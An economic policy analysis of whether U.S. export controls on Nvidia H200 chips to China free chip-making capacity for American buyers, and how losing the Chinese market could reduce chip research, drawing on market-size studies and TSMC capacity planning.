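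IFP presents these figures as upper limits because they assume that memory makers cannot produce any more stacks. The figures also assume that memory is the bottleneck. A B200 has two large processor dies and an H200 has one, so if wafers were the bottleneck, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 50,000 B200s, and the loss would be about 1.1 times China's gain. Finally, the figures assume that all the displaced chips would have gone to the United States. If only 75% would have, in line with the U.S. share of computing power, the loss falls from 1.7 to 1.3 times China's gain when memory is the bottleneck, and from 1.1 to about 0.9 times when wafers are.

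Whether the United States loses more computing power than China gains depends on which input runs out first. The 2026 memory shortage makes IFP's choice of limiting input reasonable. IFP's more basic conclusion, that making new H200s for China takes capacity from American customers, holds whichever input runs out first.

The swap need not reduce Nvidia's revenue. At $27,000 each, 100,000 H200s bring in $2.7 billion, and Nvidia would earn the same amount by selling 75,000 B200s for $36,000 each. The U.S. government also charges a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China. If Nvidia bears any of that tariff, B200s priced below $36,000 would match what it earns from the H200s after the tariff.

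### What American users gain

AI laboratories use chips for research, and with more of them they can train larger models or run more experiments. The amounts at stake were large in early 2026, when Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Making the other 1.3 million would have taken the memory needed for about 975,000 B200s, equal to more than a quarter of the 3.6 million Blackwell chips that customers were reportedly waiting for.

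Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of its data-centre revenue. The Chinese government's reluctance to approve imports thus had part of the effect an American ban would have had.

A ban on one model also frees less capacity if Chinese customers switch to another. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the controls allow. At list price, the orders are worth more than $35 billion. These cards also need wafers and memory, although their needs probably overlap less with those of the best accelerators.

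Not all the computing power that Americans gain would go to research. Kress told the December conference that cloud companies were also moving existing services, such as recommendation systems, onto accelerators. Freed chips go to buyers with money and a good place in the queue, and such a buyer may be a company improving its video feed. The chips also need electricity. Kress said that the power for data centres planned for 2027 was more or less in place, so American users could probably use extra chips for now. Beyond early 2028, she said, the availability of power depends on how many projects local authorities approve.

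In the worked example, if chips sell at market prices, the ban might cut the chip seller's research by $60 million, while American customers save $900 million and get 10,000 more chips. If those customers put a tenth of that saving into research, they would more than replace what the seller cut. If the seller keeps its price fixed instead, customers save nothing, but the seller's revenue doesn't fall and Americans get almost 17,000 more chips. In the short run, then, a ban at full capacity probably increases American innovation as a whole, even if it reduces Nvidia's part of it.

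### The GAIN AI Act and the January rule

Some members of Congress wanted to write this reasoning into law. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Jim Banks, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, would have given American customers a right of first refusal on advanced data-centre chips meant for China and other "countries of concern". Exporters would have had to advertise the chips, give Americans at least 15 business days to request them, and give those customers preference.

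The exporter would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the chip, or for a comparable one made with much the same production process or supplies. It would have had to expect no such backlog, and no loss of production capacity for Americans, in the 12 months after the export. It also could not have offered foreign customers better prices or terms than it offered Americans.

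Transformer says the bill was not an export ban, since companies could still have exported chips that Americans didn't want. At full capacity, however, it would have differed little from a ban, because a company with a long queue of American customers could not have certified that it had no backlog, and so could not have exported at all. Once the queue cleared, exports could have resumed. The bill fits the objection better than a permanent ban does, because it would have blocked sales to China only when they were likely to displace sales to Americans.

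But a right of first refusal protects Americans from waiting, not from being outbid. In the example with a market price of $40,000, every American who wants a chip at that price already has one. There is no backlog, so nobody has a reason to use the right, and 10,000 chips go to China. At a fixed price of $30,000, Americans would use the right to take all 100,000 chips. Only the clause on production capacity might have stopped the sale to China in both cases.

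The Congressional Record (2025) for 2 September shows a version of the measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate passed the bill with the measure in it on 9 October, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. That paper criticised the measure for covering even older GPUs and for reviving parts of the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025. A Brookings critique warned that the measure could weaken American leadership in AI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop it, as Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports. He argued that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips and that American firms needed to sell more widely. His concern was who would supply the world's AI chips in later years, so someone could accept the whole diversion argument and still agree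 with him.

Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to leave the measure out of the final bill, according to The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*. A few weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security included much of the idea in the January 2026 rule that made H200 licences possible. An exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal waiting times, and will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for use in the United States.

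The foundry condition is the stricter of the two if prices adjust. In the example with a market price, sales to China delay nobody, but the 10,000 chips still use capacity that would otherwise have served Americans. The foundry condition is also harder to certify, because Nvidia doesn't know what TSMC would do for AMD or Google with the same production lines. The rule includes no method for working this out, and IFP suggests that officials ask TSMC and the memory makers directly.

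The rule also caps the total computing power of a product's exports to China at half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. IFP estimates that the cap would allow about 800,000 to one million chips, nearly all of them H200s. The cap limits how much China gets, but an exporter could stay well under it and still take factory capacity from American buyers.

Warren said that if the government applied the rule "in good faith", it would not approve a single H200 licence for China. The government later approved almost 880,000 chips. IFP estimates that AMD could have supplied only about 30,000 of those under the cap, and that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s left over from before 2026. Exporting that stock would not necessarily have broken the foundry condition, but the remaining 150,000 or so chips would have had to come from new production.

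### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that there is a trade-off. In January 2026 a spokesperson said it could serve all approved H200 orders "without impacting other products or customers". It had earlier said the same about the H20 and dismissed the GAIN AI Act as an attempt to solve a problem that did not exist. Huang acknowledged the memory shortage but thought Nvidia was protected because it was the only buyer of HBM4, the newest generation of memory, which goes into Vera Rubin.

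This is plausible for chips that Nvidia has already made but harder to believe for new ones. SK Hynix and Micron, which together have close to 80% of the HBM market, use the same processes to make the dies for HBM4 and for the older HBM3e in the H200. Being the only buyer of HBM4 doesn't help Nvidia if the same production lines are busy with HBM3e. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, made a similar point to the Commerce Department about the H200 and the Blackwell systems American customers were buying, since both use HBM3e.

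Nvidia's claim could also hold for its own customers but not for the country as a whole. If it booked extra capacity at TSMC for H200s, its Blackwell and Rubin deliveries might stay on schedule while Google, Amazon or AMD got less capacity. IFP notes that Apple could be the one to lose capacity, in which case the shortage would affect people buying phones and laptops rather than AI research.

Nvidia's statements to investors are also hard to reconcile with what it tells Congress. On the November 2026 earnings call, Kress said about the new export rule that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong", according to CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang*. Two weeks later she said that cloud companies were largely finding other customers to replace the Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO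 Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. If that is true, those Chinese customers had been using computing power that others wanted. The statements to investors deserve more weight, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading its shareholders about sales.

### Chips that nobody else wants

The objection is weakest for chips that have already been made and that no American buyer wants. Blocking their sale loses revenue without freeing any factory capacity. This was largely true of the H20s left over in April 2025.

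It is less clear whether exporting the existing stock of H200s would take chips from Americans. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025 because customers preferred Blackwell. IFP accordingly finds only weak evidence that exporting the stock at current prices would leave Americans with fewer chips. But the H200s already in data centres were fully in use, so some American companies might have bought more at the right price. The reported Chinese price of $27,000 was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American sellers asked online, but above the $17,000 to $19,000 that some customers reportedly paid.

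IFP counts it as diversion if even one American customer would have bought a chip at the price offered to China. Meeting that test shows that some diversion occurs, but not that Americans would have bought all 700,000 chips. If Americans had bought none of them, blocking the exports would have cost Nvidia about $19 billion in sales. If Americans had bought them all at $19,000 each, Nvidia would have lost $8,000 a chip, or $5.6 billion. Only Nvidia's order books could show which figure is closer to the actual loss, and IFP wants the government to ask for them.

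According to CNA, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large imports. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October would cover only about 90,000 chips at $27,000 each, so Nvidia had probably not yet been paid for most of the H200s in Hong Kong. Any that it made in 2026 had already used memory and wafers that could have gone into Blackwell chips. Stopping the shipments did not recover that capacity, so a ban helps American customers only if it comes before production starts.

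## The reply that research follows the expected market

Full factories limit how many chips the industry can sell this year. But research a chip designer starts this year goes into chips it will sell several years from now, when its suppliers may have many more production lines. How much research is worth doing depends on how many customers the designer expects to have then.

In August 2023, the U.S. government was considering a ban on the A800, one of the chips Nvidia had adapted for China. Nvidia's Kress told investors that demand elsewhere was so strong that a ban would have no "immediate material impact". Over the long term, she said, it would mean a "permanent loss of an opportunity" for American industry to compete and lead in one of the world's largest markets, as reported by Butts in *Nvidia sees 'permanent loss' of business opportunity*. She also said the existing rules were achieving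 their intended results, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript August 23, 2023* (2023).

Kress was speaking for a company that wanted to keep its Chinese customers, so her long-term warning needs other evidence to support it. But Nvidia's enormous sales since then don't refute the warning, because she also expected strong sales in the short run.

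### How much research a market can pay for

A company pays for a chip design once, however many chips it sells. Suppose an improvement would cost $95 million to develop and add $1,000 to the profit on each chip. It is worth $100 million to a firm that expects to sell 100,000 chips, but only $90 million to a firm that expects to sell 90,000. The second firm will skip the improvement even if it has plenty of cash. Economists call the tendency to do more research for a larger market the market-size effect.

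To see how strong the effect could be, let r be the firm's research spending and S the number of chips it expects to sell. Research makes the chip better, which raises the profit on each one to mr^b. Here m sets the scale of the profit, and b, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to research diminish. The firm chooses r to maximise

mSr^b − r.

It should keep spending until the last dollar of research brings in exactly one dollar of profit:

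bmSr^(b−1) = 1, so r = (bmS)^(1/(1−b)).

Research therefore grows as S to the power 1/(1−b), faster than the market. The improvement in the chip, r^b, is the model's measure of innovation and grows as S to the power b/(1−b).

With b = 0.5, research grows with the square of the market, and innovation grows in proportion to the market. If the market is 10% smaller, research is 19% lower (0.9² = 0.81) and innovation is 10% lower. For example, a designer that expects to sell 100,000 chips might do best to spend $400 million on research and earn $8,000 a chip. If it expected to sell 90,000, it would do best to spend $324 million and earn $7,200 a chip.

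The forecasts by BCG and Trelysa Long at ITIF assume instead that research stays a fixed share of revenue. A firm that loses 10% of its revenue would then cut research by 10%, which lowers innovation by only about 5% if b = 0.5. The table compares the two approaches when the market shrinks by 10%.

| b | Fall in research | Fall in innovation | Fall in innovation if research falls by only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
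| 0.2 | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 15% | 6% |

A firm that spends a fixed share of revenue on research cuts research when its revenue falls, whereas a firm in the market-size model cuts it when its sales forecast falls, even if current revenue is at a record high. In the market-size model, the firm doesn't cut research in response to a drop in revenue that it expects to be temporary.

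Firms probably adjust their research spending less precisely than the model predicts. If the designer in the example kept spending $400 million after its market shrank to 90,000 chips, its profit after research would be $320 million instead of $324 million. Managers who worry about falling behind a rival could easily decide that keeping their engineers is worth $4 million.

Research spending also comes in large, indivisible amounts. Siebert and Zulehner base their model of competition among DRAM makers on the fact that a firm must earn back its research costs on each new generation to survive. McKinsey estimates that designing a 5-nanometre chip costs $540 million. If each chip earned $5,000 before research costs, the firm would have to sell 108,000 to break even. If it expected to sell 140,000, losing 30,000 Chinese sales would leave the project barely profitable, but losing 35,000 would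 end it. The same control could therefore end one company's project without changing another's plans.

### When factories can grow

Expected sales depend on capacity as well as demand. In the earlier example, Americans want 130 − P thousand chips at a price of P thousand dollars, Chinese customers want 50 − P thousand, and the industry can make only 100,000. Suppose that, given a few years, the industry can add capacity at $20,000 a chip, including normal profits for the designer and its suppliers. Firms keep adding capacity as long as chips sell for more than that, so the price eventually settles at $20,000.

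| | Price | Chips for Americans | Chips for China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity, with China | $40,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Fixed capacity, without China | $30,000 | 100,000 | none | 100,000 |
| Expanded capacity, with China | $20,000 | 110,000 | 30,000 | 140,000 |
| Expanded capacity, without China | $20,000 | 110,000 | none | 110,000 |

A ban gives Americans 10,000 more chips a year while capacity is short, but it permanently shrinks the designer's market by 21%. With b = 0.5, the designer would do 38% less research, and its research would improve the chips 21% less. Once capacity is no longer short, Americans would have 110,000 chips with or without the ban, but the chips would be worse with it.

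This result assumes that new capacity costs the same however much the industry builds. Suppose that every thousand chips of capacity beyond 110,000 raises the price the industry needs by $100 a chip, perhaps because toolmakers can't keep up. With China in the market, the price would settle at $22,500. The industry would make 135,000 chips, and Americans would get 107,500 of them. Americans would then permanently lose some chips to Chinese buyers, though far fewer than in the short run. The example also assumes that suppliers such as TSMC would build capacity for Chinese customers, which depends on how long they expect governments to let those customers buy.

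If the factories stayed full for many years, Chinese demand could still encourage research by raising prices. Customers buy accelerators for their computing power, so a chip that is 10% faster should sell for roughly 10% more, which is $4,000 when the price is $40,000 and $3,000 when it is $30,000. In the model, Chinese demand would then raise m instead of S, with the same effect on research. But if the seller holds its price down and lets customers queue, as Nvidia seems to do, more Chinese demand only lengthens the queue and adds no reason to improve the chips.

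### Evidence from drugs and exports

Companies with larger markets usually do more research, but that doesn't show that the market causes the research, because research also improves products, which wins more customers. The most useful studies look at changes in market size that the companies didn't cause.

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby boomers to study how market size affects drug innovation. As this large generation reached middle age, the market shrank for drugs that mostly young people take and grew for those that middle-aged people take. Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and used survey data to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They held these spending patterns fixed, so only changes in population and income affected their estimate of the potential market. They then compared this estimate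 with the drugs U.S. regulators approved between 1970 and 2000.

A 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Actual sales also seem to have grown by about 4% for every 1% of growth in the potential market, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to actual sales, as they would in the model with b = 0.5.

Acemoglu and Linn also found that approvals rose at about the same time as the market or, for drugs with a new active ingredient, up to five years earlier. Since a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, companies must have started work 10 to 20 years before the market grew. This is good evidence that research can follow expected sales and not just current ones.

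Later estimates vary widely. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that a 10% larger market brings only about 2.5% more new drugs. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a 2025 review from the University of Southern California, estimates that a 10% fall in expected revenue reduces innovation by 2.5% to 15% in the long run, which corresponds to values of b from 0.2 to 0.6. *Understanding biopharmaceutical investment decision-making* cites published estimates from 2.3% to 60%, though the top of that range would be hard to believe for chips.

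Market size may also affect some kinds of research more than others. *Market Size and Research: Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins) found that Medicare Part D, which expanded drug coverage for older Americans, had no detectable effect on biomedical research in the following decade. If chips are similar, losing the Chinese market would reduce product development more than the basic science behind it.

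Drugs also show how long the damage can take to appear. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of legislation, has modelled a 15% to 25% fall in expected returns for the most profitable fifth of drugs. In its model, according to Healthcare Economist (2025), 0.5% fewer new drugs appear each year in the first decade and 8% fewer in the third. These figures are assumptions, and according to the California review they are too cautious. Chips take much less time to develop than drugs, but a study of only the first two or three years after an export control could still miss most of its effect.

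Chips also become outdated quickly, which makes customers in the distant future less important. In Acemoglu and Linn's theory, a company gains little from investing too far ahead of a larger market, because a rival will probably overtake its product before that market arrives. Nvidia replaces its newest accelerators within a few years, so the Chinese market of 2028 should matter much more to its current research than the Chinese market of 2040.

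Evidence on exporters is closer to the case of chips. In *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022) studied French manufacturers between 1995 and 2012. For each firm, they took the countries that already bought its exports and measured how those countries' imports of the same products from everywhere except France changed. A firm in Lyon can't cause Brazil to buy more pumps from Germany, so these changes should reflect demand and not the firm's own inventions.

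When export demand rose, the firms' sales rose almost immediately, but their new patents came two to five years later. A 1% rise in export demand led to 0.81% more patents in the more cautious of two estimates and 2.2% more in the other. Only firms that were already more productive than the median responded. Aghion and colleagues attribute this to competition, because a growing market attracts new rivals, who take business mainly from weaker firms. One would expect firms like Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to respond.

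However, the French firms could make more goods when demand rose, whereas a chip designer whose suppliers are full cannot. The French results therefore apply to chips only once capacity can grow, or if Chinese demand raises prices. The changes in demand were also small, differing by only about nine percentage points between the bottom and top tenths of the distribution, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of losing a whole country as a market at once.

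The drug study by Acemoglu and Linn compares categories of drugs that gained market with categories that lost it, and the French study by Aghion and colleagues makes the same comparison between firms in the same industry. If a drug company moves scientists from acne to heart disease, the difference between the two categories grows but the total amount of research does not. Likewise, a French exporter might hire engineers away from a competitor. The estimates could therefore overstate how much American innovation as a whole falls when Nvidia loses customers, since some of the work would move to other products or firms.

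Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) study export controls directly in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*. In an early draft, they report that American suppliers lost revenue and staff after the government put their Chinese customers on the Entity List, and that the suppliers' patents became less valuable and drew fewer citations. They also review earlier work showing that Canadian factories innovated more after tariff cuts helped them export, and that Argentine firms invested in better technology after Brazil lowered its tariffs. These studies all suggest that innovation rises and falls with access to foreign markets, but most of them concern firms that could expand production.

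### Learning by making chips

A larger market can also improve chips by giving manufacturers more practice. Early in a memory chip's production, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, and with experience the share can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this effect for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and each firm's market share.

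They found that costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's accumulated experience doubled. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. But in five of the seven generations, experience with the previous generation made no significant difference. A company that lost Chinese orders for one generation of DRAM would therefore start the next with only a small disadvantage, which weakens the case for a death spiral.

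Later research complicates this finding. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) finds that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROM, another type of memory. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* returns to DRAM and finds less learning overall after accounting for firms making several products at once, with most of the learning coming early in a product's life.

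The best evidence for logic chips comes from Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they bought from foundries between 2004 and 2019. Costs fell by about 22% (margin of error 16% to 28%) each time experience doubled. Experience with one manufacturing process helped foundries with others, and some of it also spread abroad. Ignoring both kinds of spillover lowers the estimate to 4.5%, so the 22% figure depends on how much late entrants actually learned from the leaders.

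They also estimate that foundries in Taiwan would have charged about 9% more if they had cared only about current profit. By keeping prices low, the foundries won more orders and gained more experience, which made later chips cheaper to produce. So even a foundry with plenty of customers today has reason to think about the size of its future market.

Learning from the extra production would probably have little effect on the price of accelerators. In the long-run example, the industry makes 140,000 chips with China and 110,000 without. If accumulated output differs by the same proportion, a learning rate of 20% to 22% makes manufacturing costs 7% to 8% lower with China. But manufacturing accounts for only about a quarter of what Nvidia charges, so the saving is about 2% of the price. Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers would also hold most of the knowledge, though American designers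 would benefit from cheaper and more reliable production.

While factories are full, Chinese orders provide no extra practice, because they displace other orders. Irwin and Klenow's method assumes that DRAM makers had spare capacity, which was reasonable for most of the years they studied. Chinese orders for older chips might also slow learning. A foundry that makes H200s instead of a newer accelerator gets more practice with a product it already makes well and less with one that still has many faults to fix.

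### Where the effect weakens

The market outside China is huge and growing quickly. Suppose Nvidia would otherwise have made a tenth of its sales in China. If its sales grew by 75% a year, it would reach any given level of sales about ten weeks later without China. At 10% growth, the delay would be just over a year. In the model, Nvidia still does 19% less research than it would have done with China, because the same percentage applies to a market of any size. But returns to research may diminish faster than the model assumes once a company funds all its best ideas.

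There is some evidence that the extra research is less productive. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that the additional drugs may be less effective than the average new drug. Aghion and colleagues' more cautious estimate is that the extra French patents received about 1.6 citations each, compared with an average of 3.3. But their other estimate is 6.7, so the French data are inconclusive.

A shortage of engineers would also weaken the effect. When chip companies want to do more research, they may mostly bid up the pay of people who already work in the field. Suppose hiring 1% more engineers requires 1% higher pay, and b is still 0.5. Then a market 10% smaller reduces research spending by 13%, but the number of engineers employed falls by only 7% and innovation by about 3.5%. Some of the engineers whom chip designers no longer hire would also go to AI laboratories and other American firms.

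Money alone can't easily overcome such a shortage on the factory floor either. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* shows that chip makers improve their output through deliberate engineering work, not simply by making more chips. It doesn't measure how scarce the engineers are, but it suggests that a factory that gets more orders but no more engineers would improve less than the usual estimates imply.

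The effect is also weaker if China can buy only older models, as under the January 2026 rule. Nvidia has already done the research for the H200, so selling more of them now rewards past work. Nvidia would profit from Chinese sales of a future accelerator only once the chip was old enough to export. Suppose China can buy it three years after launch, when it earns half the original profit per chip, and Nvidia discounts future profits by 10% a year. If China buys one chip for every nine sold elsewhere, its purchases are worth only about 4.2% as much to Nvidia as the sales elsewhere. Losing them shrinks the effective market by about 4% and reduces research by about 8% instead of 19%.

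After the policy reversals of 2025 and 2026, Nvidia also has to guess whether it will be able to sell to China at all. Suppose it sees a 30% chance of having full access to China when its next chips are ready, and that China would then buy one chip for every nine sold elsewhere. Possible Chinese sales then add only about 3% to its expected market. With b = 0.5, a permanent ban would reduce its research by about 6%. Lifting the controls would raise research by much more than that only if Nvidia believed both governments would leave the market open.

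## How full logic factories are and what makes them expand

The number of accelerators Nvidia can sell in 2028 depends on the factories TSMC is planning or building now. If TSMC would build the same factories with or without Chinese customers, those customers can't add much to Nvidia's future sales. If TSMC would build more factories to meet Chinese demand, a lasting ban shrinks the whole industry, and the market-size argument applies in full.

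### The shortage in 2025 and 2026

TSMC names its manufacturing processes after lengths, with shorter lengths for newer processes. The newest, 2-nanometre, entered mass production in late 2025. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips on processes from the 5-nanometre family, and Vera Rubin on the newer 3-nanometre process.

TSMC's advanced production was already full in late 2025. That October, its managers described capacity for AI chips as very tight in both wafer production and packaging, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. In January 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should fix it before worrying about electricity or anything else (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

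By July, Wei was describing packaging capacity as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). An analyst on the call suggested that customers wanted 30% to 50% more wafers made on 3-nanometre and newer processes than TSMC could produce. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big".

Other evidence supports Wei, which matters because a supplier can gain from customers believing that its product is scarce. In September, 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all still short, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC's sales also kept beating its forecasts. In January it expected 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%. *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that in October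 the company expected 44%, and that its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said demand for CoWoS remained strong.

Prices are rising, but only modestly for such a large shortage. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described plans, which TSMC has not confirmed, to charge up to 20% more for CoWoS and 5% to 10% more for advanced wafers in 2027. Customers who want more than their allocation might pay up to 25% more. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much but that his customers could not survive it. Like Nvidia, TSMC seems to make customers wait rather than charge as much as it could.

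### Shared lines and the switch to Vera Rubin

TSMC can move capacity between generations of chips. It is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre wafers, and its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines support one another, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The sales figures fit this. If wafers made up a steady share of revenue, TSMC's 3-nanometre sales grew by about 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while its 5-nanometre sales hardly changed.

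AI companies have also taken capacity from makers of phones and other products. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Huang, Patel cited estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI would use 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Even if total output did not grow, that shift would give AI customers 43% more wafers. But TSMC could not shift that much again, because other customers would have only 14% of the output left.

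The most direct evidence that Chinese orders displace others is that Nvidia switched TSMC capacity from H200s to Vera Rubin in March 2026. Exame's *Nvidia paralisa fabricação de chips H200 para China e tem nova estratégia* (2026), citing Financial Times reporting, says Nvidia already had 250,000 finished H200s. Nvidia had little prospect of selling them soon but could use the capacity elsewhere immediately.

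The switch doesn't show how many chips for other customers the H200s had displaced. The two products use different processes, so it is unclear which machines changed over. Vera Rubin systems were also not due to go into service until later in the year, so some of the capacity might have had no better use in January. But restarting H200 supply would reportedly have taken only about three months, so new Chinese orders could start displacing other products about that soon.

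How many chips are displaced depends on which input is scarce, and testing may now be one of the scarcest. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as one from the H200's generation. If TSMC and its partners were short only of testing machines, making 100,000 H200s would displace 25,000 to 33,000 B200s. By the method the Institute for Progress (IFP) used for memory, Americans would lose about 0.6 to 0.8 times the computing power that China gained, compared with 1.7 times when memory is the bottleneck. Wei said in July that testers were in short supply, but so was almost everything else.

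A customer other than Nvidia may get the freed capacity. Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites" among customers. Chen reports that Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna, received more 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 after expanding its AI chip designs, although Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced production.

### Where factories have room

The shortage does not extend to most older chips. Wei said in July that TSMC's older processes were short of capacity only for products related to AI. The main ones are power-management chips, which data centres need in large numbers, and some sensors. Demand for other products was "not that strong". TSMC is closing two old factories that use smaller wafers and plans to use the space for advanced production.

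Consumer markets are also weak. Higher memory prices have raised the prices of cheap phones and computers, and in October TSMC still expected this to hold back demand in 2027. Makers of expensive phones, which buy most of TSMC's advanced phone chips, have suffered less. But the export controls don't cover most ordinary consumer chips.

Other companies have some spare capacity too. AI chip firms that can't get enough from TSMC have turned to other foundries, packaging companies and testing companies, as Chen (2026) describes in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*. Wei welcomed a competing packaging method from Intel, because customers who can package their chips elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers. Spare wafer capacity at a rival foundry helps little in the short run, since, according to Wei, a designer needs two or three years to make full use of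 a new advanced process and another one or two to reach high output.

### How TSMC decides what to build

TSMC spends money on factories years before it can sell anything from them. A new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Wei said in January that the company's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. Its managers were planning for 2028 and 2029.

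Customers may not want the chips by then. TSMC would already have paid for the tools and would have to keep writing off their cost even if they sat idle. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". He spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they had the money to pay.

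Customers' forecasts are usually too high in total. Wei believes each customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, two chip designers competing for the same cloud company's order may each honestly expect to win it, and TSMC would build twice the capacity needed if it believed both. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of the market. It also checks the buildings and server racks of planned data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in a warehouse. By October it had sent its own staff to check progress and electricity supplies at American data centres, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of that month's call.

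Customers can make their forecasts more believable by committing money. In October 2026, Nvidia announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates (the boards under the chips), packaging, testing and optical parts (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). The suppliers are to deliver the extra capacity in 2027 and 2028. The deals reserve supplies for Nvidia and pay for capacity that suppliers might otherwise have thought too risky to build.

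TSMC has responded to the AI boom by raising its capital spending, from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and in April it expected to reach the upper end. It raised the plan to $60 billion to $64 billion in July and kept it there in October. CEO C.C. Wei gave growing demand as the main reason for the July increase but said that tools had also become more expensive, so capacity will grow less than spending.

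TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, then move on to the next process. But it is now building several more factories for its 3-nanometre process, which has been in production since 2022.

| 3-nanometre factory | Expected start of production | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | On schedule |
| Second Arizona factory | Third quarter of 2027 | Building finished, tools going in |
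| Another factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 | Announced in October |
| Second factory in Japan | 2028 | On schedule |

TSMC had almost 20 factories under construction in October, according to 张's transcript and Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). It plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, for wafers and packaging, and expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. It has no firm schedule for spending that money because the timing depends on the market.

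TSMC's managers don't cite China as a reason for expanding. They cite AI in general and, for Arizona, American customers. But Chinese demand could still have led them to build more.

### Huang's argument about bottlenecks

Jensen Huang thinks the industry can expand quickly if it knows the demand is there. When Patel asked how TSMC and the memory makers could keep doubling output, given how few companies make the machines they need, Huang said this was "easy to do within two or three years" and "You just need a demand signal." In his view, no bottleneck in chip production lasts longer than that. He was more worried about electricity and finding enough plumbers and electricians.

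Huang also said that he persuades suppliers to invest by telling their chief executives how large he expects the market to become. They believe him, he said, because Nvidia can buy what they make and sell it on. For example, he said Micron's managers invested heavily in AI memory after he described the coming demand. If Huang is right, Chinese orders displace American ones for only two or three years. After that, suppliers will have built enough factories to fill both countries' orders, and a ban would only make the industry smaller.

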